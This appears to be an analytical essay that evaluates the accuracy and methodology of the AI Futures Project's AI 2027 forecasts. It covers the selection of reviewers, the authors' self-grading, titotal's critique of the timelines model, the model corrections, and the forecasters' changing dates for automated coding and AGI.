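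For a while the project's forecasters moved towards FutureSearch's forecasts. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) gives Lifland's median as of January 2026 as early 2032 and Kokotajlo's as late 2029. In April both medians moved about a year and a half earlier, and the FutureSearch author's moved from 2032 to 2031, partly because of what Anthropic's Mythos could do. METR's November report then led the project to move its dates earlier still. On the evidence so far, the people selected for expecting AGI soon have been closer to the truth than the more cautious forecasters they hired.

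### Who read the drafts

The AI Futures Project thanks 79 of its hundreds of reviewers by name. The sceptic Gary Marcus is one of them, and a commenter on a critique by the blogger titotal reports that he received the full draft and the background research. But many of the others work on AI safety or write about it. Ajeya Cotra, Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt, Rose Hadshar and Zvi Mowshowitz, who often appear as outside voices on AI timelines, all read drafts, as did three members of Samotsvety. Their agreement with the project counts for less than a stranger's would. The list includes only people who allowed the project to name them, so it may leave out some who disliked what they read.

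The project also consulted hundreds of people through a tabletop exercise in which players act out the arrival of AGI. Participants have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The exercise begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder, so it could help the authors work out how governments might react but could not test whether such a coder would exist by then.

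After publication, outsiders and the authors found mistakes in the timelines model, and nearly all had made the dates too early. In May 2025, changes suggested or inspired by a reader, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029 in one version of the model and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other. In December the authors reported a programming error that had made the second version's date about nine months too early. They also withdrew an argument for faster growth and corrected Lifland's reasoning about the cost and speed gap, which had made the gap look too small.

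Honest mistakes should make some forecast dates too early and others too late. Perhaps authors and reviewers who found 2027 plausible did not closely check the steps that led to that date. But the people who look for errors after publication are selected too, since those who think the dates are too early have the most reason to look. The corrections also did not make the project's forecasts reliable, because the model it released in December 2025 underestimated how much AI would be speeding up research by November 2026.

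### Why selection does not settle the matter

People who expect AGI soon can reply that they took up the subject because the arguments persuaded them. Similarly, most biologists accept evolution, but not because the profession attracts believers. Nuño Sempere, Lifland's teammate at Samotsvety, quotes a colleague who makes a similar point. As a young man, the colleague argued for evolution against creationists, and his side also had a ready answer to every objection.

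Sempere still thinks selection is a serious problem. A small, clever group has spent years building arguments about AGI, while no group has put the same effort into arguments against. A machine learning engineer who finds the case unconvincing goes back to work instead of spending years on a rebuttal. So newcomers hear the group's polished arguments and only improvised objections to them, and the group seems to win whether or not it is right. Sempere was writing mainly about extinction risk, but he also doubted that AGI would come soon. In early 2023 he gave a 40% chance that dangerous, power-seeking AI would be feasible by 2070, which looks low after the last two years.

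The AI Digest's survey for 2025 shows that a selected group can forecast well. According to Epoch AI, 90% of the survey's participants expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2040, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The group was still mostly right about the next year's scores on tests of AI research skills.

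The project also published the code for its models, so outsiders could test them as well as argue about motives. FutureSearch ran the code with its own assumptions, and Johnson's suggestions changed the results. But the inputs are mostly judgement, as the project itself warns. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need a METR time horizon of ten years of work, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic estimated six weeks. Outsiders can rerun the model with their own figures, but most of the people who have thought about the question long enough to have a figure already believed that AGI might be close.

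## How the AI Futures Project's own forecasts have scored

*AI 2027* is deliberately full of numbers and dates, which makes it easier to grade than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. By February 2026 the scenario's predictions for 2025 had come due, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared them with what had happened. It concluded that AI was moving at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, but they were grading their own work and decided what to count and how to average it.

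### Scoring a story by its speed

The authors convert each result into a pace of progress, where 1 means the world is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The scenario's leading company reaches $500 billion in June, between two and three months later, while OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months. Dividing the first period by the second gives a pace a little below 0.5, and Lifland put it at 44% in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. A four-month delay lowers the pace a lot when so little time has passed. In the same discussion, a few months after the grading, he said valuations were close to the $1 trillion that the scenario gives for April 2026.

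| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Computing power | Steady growth, with ever larger training runs | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
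| How much AI speeds up AI research | Already noticeable in early 2025 | Reached the scenario's starting level around the end of 2025 |

How accurately the project forecast METR's 80% time horizon depends on which of its predictions is used. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, as AI 2027 does. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project had published, which contained an error.

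The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging all 15 equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains in a footnote that the AI Futures Project instead grouped the predictions by subject and averaged the groups, which gives 58% to 66%. The project had a good reason to choose the method that lowered its score, because it is fairly sure how much computing power companies will have and much less sure what abilities that computing power will produce.

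A note added in July 2026 raised the estimated pace to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. But the August range comes from a different set of questions. They had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included their bad miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had gone well. They also began scoring AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. Some of the apparent acceleration since February may therefore come from the change in questions.

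The scenario goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and got mid-2028 to mid-2030. The calculation assumes that the world will follow the same path at a constant fraction of the speed, which is a strong assumption because nobody has seen an explosion in AI research.

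### What the grades leave out

Second Thoughts argued that the 65% obscured the most important result, a pace of only 17% on AI speeding up its own development. The whole scenario depends on that speedup. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Growth was about as steep as they had expected but started from a lower level. This makes the error less alarming, but their starting estimate was still wrong. The 17% was also superseded after METR's November report on Anthropic, when the authors judged that the world was five months ahead of the scenario on the same measure.

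The February grading also went through the story sentence by sentence, and the authors found most of it on track. The scenario predicted that in 2025 AI assistants would struggle to find users while coding agents started to change programmers' work, and both happened. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead, but the real lead was between zero and two months. It also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and the authors name a possible counterexample, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. They admit that some passages were easy to get right, such as the one about companies training models on a written specification, which companies were already doing when the scenario was published.

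The 2026 chapters did worse on politics. In the story, the Chinese government merges its AI companies' efforts in mid-2026 and makes computing power a high priority. Lifland and colleagues found no sign of this by August, although the gap between the best American and Chinese models was near the six months they had predicted. Their largest error concerned public worry about AI, which did not increase in the survey they had chosen. They still thought AI had become more prominent and wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, but they reported the miss.

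Revenue is the easiest prediction for outsiders to check, and it has grown faster than the scenario predicted. The scenario's leading company reaches annualized revenue of $55 billion at the end of 2026, but Anthropic's was already about $65 billion in September. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, but he relies on the project's own estimate of 70% to 90%, so his verdict adds little to the project's.

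None of these grades covers the part of *AI 2027* that made it famous. A commenter at Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, one in which things go on normally until early 2027 and one in which AI suddenly takes over most office work, and argued that the first does not imply the second. Lifland expects evidence that separates the fast and slow views to appear before AGI, though he thinks it will need careful interpretation. In February he and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

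### titotal's critique of the timelines model

The argument for the scenario's date came from a separate model, which Lifland and Jurkovic published as a supplement. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through its code, about 300 lines. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) objected less to the authors' estimates than to the model structure that turned them into dates.

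The simpler of the model's two versions starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that doubles every 4.5 months. It runs until the horizon reaches the length a superhuman coder would need, which Lifland put at ten years of work and Jurkovic at six weeks. In about half of the simulations, the doubling time stays the same. In most of the others, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6.

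After *n* doublings, the time elapsed is 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. This total stays below 45 months however many doublings occur, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The table shows the resulting dates, counting a year of work as 2,000 hours.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Time if doublings stay the same length | Time if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
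| 15 minutes | Six weeks | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | Ten years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | Ten years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Because the model made each doubling of the time horizon 10% shorter than the last, Lifland and Jurkovic could disagree by a factor of 80 about the horizon a superhuman coder needs and still get dates only eight months apart. Starting with a horizon 60 billion times shorter adds only another eight months. When a Reddit user tried this on the project's own code, the most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The 10% figure matters much more. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and if it were 15% shorter, after 30. The forecast gave no clear reason for choosing 10% and treated it as certain.

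titotal accepted that a curve can go to infinity and still be a fair approximation for a few years. But it then needs good evidence behind it, and titotal found the evidence weak for several reasons:

- The simulations with steady doublings speed up as well, because the model adds a separate boost from AI helping with research.
- Run backwards, the model implies that AI progress was two-thirds faster in early 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI was 3% to 30%.
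- Once the boost is included, the accelerating curve fits METR's past measurements badly.
- One of the authors' arguments for acceleration was that companies now release models sooner after training them. Correcting for this makes recent progress look slower.

The more complicated version, which the authors preferred, was supposed to start from a curve fitted to scores on the RE-Bench research tasks, but the code never used the curve. Each forecaster had entered a date by hand, and Lifland said the curve had "informed" these dates. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the word after finding the dates in one of its tables, but still thought it would mislead most readers.

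The project had also published a graph of the accelerating trend that did not come from the model. It left out the two earliest AI systems and showed one system's horizon at twice its real length. Kokotajlo and Alexander had plotted new results on it as weak evidence for their forecast. When Lifland checked the graph against real runs of the model, he agreed that it was not representative.

titotal's last argument applies to anyone who forecasts this way. METR's trend then had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two formulas to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fitted almost equally well. One gives an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves with a plausible story behind each gave dates for a superhuman coder that ranged from less than a year away to never.

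### The authors' reply and the new models

Lifland replied under the post the same day, thanking titotal and offering a $500 bounty. He first wrote that the criticisms would not move the project's median much, then edited the comment to say that they might. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, reports the full effect of the corrections that titotal and Peter Johnson had prompted. Together, they moved the simpler version's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The project admitted that it had not run the model backwards before publishing. With the programming error fixed, the accelerating curve fitted the past much better, which the project attributed to luck.

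They still defended acceleration itself. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such an AI will ever exist, the curve has to bend upwards at some point. The skills needed for long tasks also overlap. Going from hundred-year projects to five-hundred-year ones takes few new skills, while going from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones takes many. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said he now puts a 90% probability on some form of acceleration, up from 45%.

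This is a reasonable argument about where the curve ends up, but it is little help in predicting when the curve gets there. A forecaster who accepts it still has to choose how much shorter each doubling gets, and the past data hardly constrain that choice. The reply therefore doesn't answer titotal's main objection.

The AI Futures Project's broader defence was that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition. A student deciding whether to spend years at law school has to assume something about when AI will change the profession, even if they don't put a number on it. The project thinks a model combined with intuition is a better basis for such a decision than intuition alone. titotal would rather people chose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The project agrees, but thinks such plans must also allow for AGI arriving soon.

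The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced the old one. With every setting at Lifland's median, the old model had put a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was accelerating, and the new one put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided up the five years roughly like this:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
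| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |
| Revised estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |

Much of the first two years came from a mistake the authors had not noticed. The old model assumed that improvements to AI software never become harder to find, so doubling research effort would permanently double the speed of progress.

The new model also had weaknesses. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in it. The one that controls how fast the doublings shrink could alone move Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built a version with eight parameters and no time horizons. It assumes that people remain the bottleneck on whatever work AI cannot yet do, so if AI does a fraction *f* of the work, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. At 99%, that is 100 times as fast. His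 median date for 99% automation was 2032, and he concluded that the project's results were fairly robust to simplification. This supports the project's forecasts, but Kwa spent about 15 hours on his model, and it is not an independent check because he took some of its inputs from other timelines models.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on time horizons by adding two other starting points, company revenue and coding uplift. For uplift, it assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

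Uplift is a better measure than time horizon because the level required is less uncertain. Requiring an uplift of 32, as the full model does, adds less than four months to the forecast. Kokotajlo had wondered whether the time horizon needed was one month or a hundred years, a difference of ten doublings, or more than three years at his estimated pace. However, present uplift is much harder to measure than time horizon. If it were 1.2, near the top of what METR had found in its study of programmers, the forecast date would be a year later, in May 2029.

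Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date for Automated Coder, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three and fed them into the same underlying model. Lifland and colleagues say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift calculation before settling on his figures for it.

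### How the dates moved

The project changed its main milestone, which makes its dates hard to compare. In the table, AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, and AC means Automated Coder. All dates are medians.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
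| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts later throughout 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland did so in July after corrections to the timelines model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and again in November because of early results from the new model. Kokotajlo moved his in August after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose reasoning he largely accepted. In November he said events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and by the end of the year he was mostly following the new model. The authors said improvements to their modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had.

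In April 2026 the evidence moved their forecasts the other way. METR had revised its test, and the newest models kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for Automated Coder from three years of work to one. On a plain exponential starting from the hour and a half METR had measured by that spring, three years of work is 12 doublings away, which takes 66 months at his old pace. One year is a little over 10 doublings away, which takes 42 months at his new pace. Most of the two-year difference comes from the faster doubling.

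The AI Futures Project also gave some weight to insiders. Researchers it respected at AI companies repeatedly said, in public and in private, that AI would automate research even sooner than the project expected. The project reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. But the project also noted that many other researchers expected Automated Coder later, and it did not rely heavily on either group. Its forecasters' medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

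The August changes were smaller. Kokotajlo set his date one month earlier than the model's because the scenario's pace pointed to mid-2027. Lifland set his later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that Automated Coder would arrive before January 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030. Lifland's equivalent dates were June 2027 and October 2070. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, had a median of January 2029.

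In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030. His median for Automated Coder in August 2026 was also 2030, but Automated Coder is the easier milestone, so his date for a superhuman coder would have been later by then.

### What the credentials contributed

Lifland's tournament experience shows most clearly in how he treated his own model. In April 2025, his preferred version predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he forecast 2030 because he thought the model probably contained mistakes he had not found. He adjusted in the right direction, but by too little to cover the errors found over the next eight months. The corrections alone moved the simpler version's date more than two years later, and the new model in December put the milestone later still. Giving probabilities, offering bounties to critics and grading forecasts publicly are similar habits,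 and few people who make predictions about AI have all of them.

Skill in forecasting tournaments is not the skill needed to build a model. Tournament forecasters submit a number, and nobody inspects the code behind it. Testing the project's model on past data would have exposed one of its worst faults, but that was left to a physicist working in his spare time. The project also broke a basic rule of tournaments by not settling exactly what its question meant. Until August 2026 its documents implied that the dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but the forecasters had not thought much about this, and some had assumed the opposite. They now forecast what will happen if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. That is clearer, but the dates will be impossible to score if a government intervenes.

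Kokotajlo's time on a capabilities team at OpenAI should have helped him most in judging how much AI speeds up the people who build it, which outsiders can't observe directly. This is what the project has misjudged most badly. By its own later estimates, the scenario's starting figure for early 2025 was too high, and the project's model then gave far too low a probability to the speed-up that METR reported in November 2026. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a year before the first of these errors, and current employees also disagree about the figure, so the errors are more a sign of how little a former insider can know than of poor judgment on his part.

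### Revising often

A forecaster who has used all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to move earlier, they should do so now. Kokotajlo fell short of this in December 2025, when he wrote that he had private information suggesting somewhat earlier dates and expected to revise in that direction within a few months. He left his median unchanged and widened the range around it. Three months later he moved his median for Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, for reasons that were nearly all public.

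Three of his revisions in a row also moved his date later, and the next three, counting November's, moved it earlier. This is only weak evidence that he updates too slowly. Someone who always moves too little will produce runs like that, but if each direction were a coin toss, six revisions would still show at most one change of direction about 19% of the time.

The reasons for the revisions matter more than their number. The 2026 revisions mostly followed new models and new measurements, and a forecaster who ignored these would have done worse. The 2025 revisions mostly followed the discovery of mistakes that a more careful first version would have avoided. Fixing those mistakes improved the model but, as far as anyone can tell yet, did not make its dates more accurate, because other errors had been pushing the dates in the opposite direction. Lifland has also acknowledged a less respectable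 cause. He does not remember exactly why he moved his AGI median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but according to the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, he guesses it was partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines".

Most of the revisions were small compared with the forecasters' stated uncertainty. Kokotajlo's median moved by about seven months between April and August 2026, while the range from his 10% date to his 90% date covered more than three years. A reader who planned around the median would have had to change plans at least five times, but one who planned around the range would have had little reason to change them. The November revision puts Kokotajlo's AGI date back near where it was when he published *AI 2027*.
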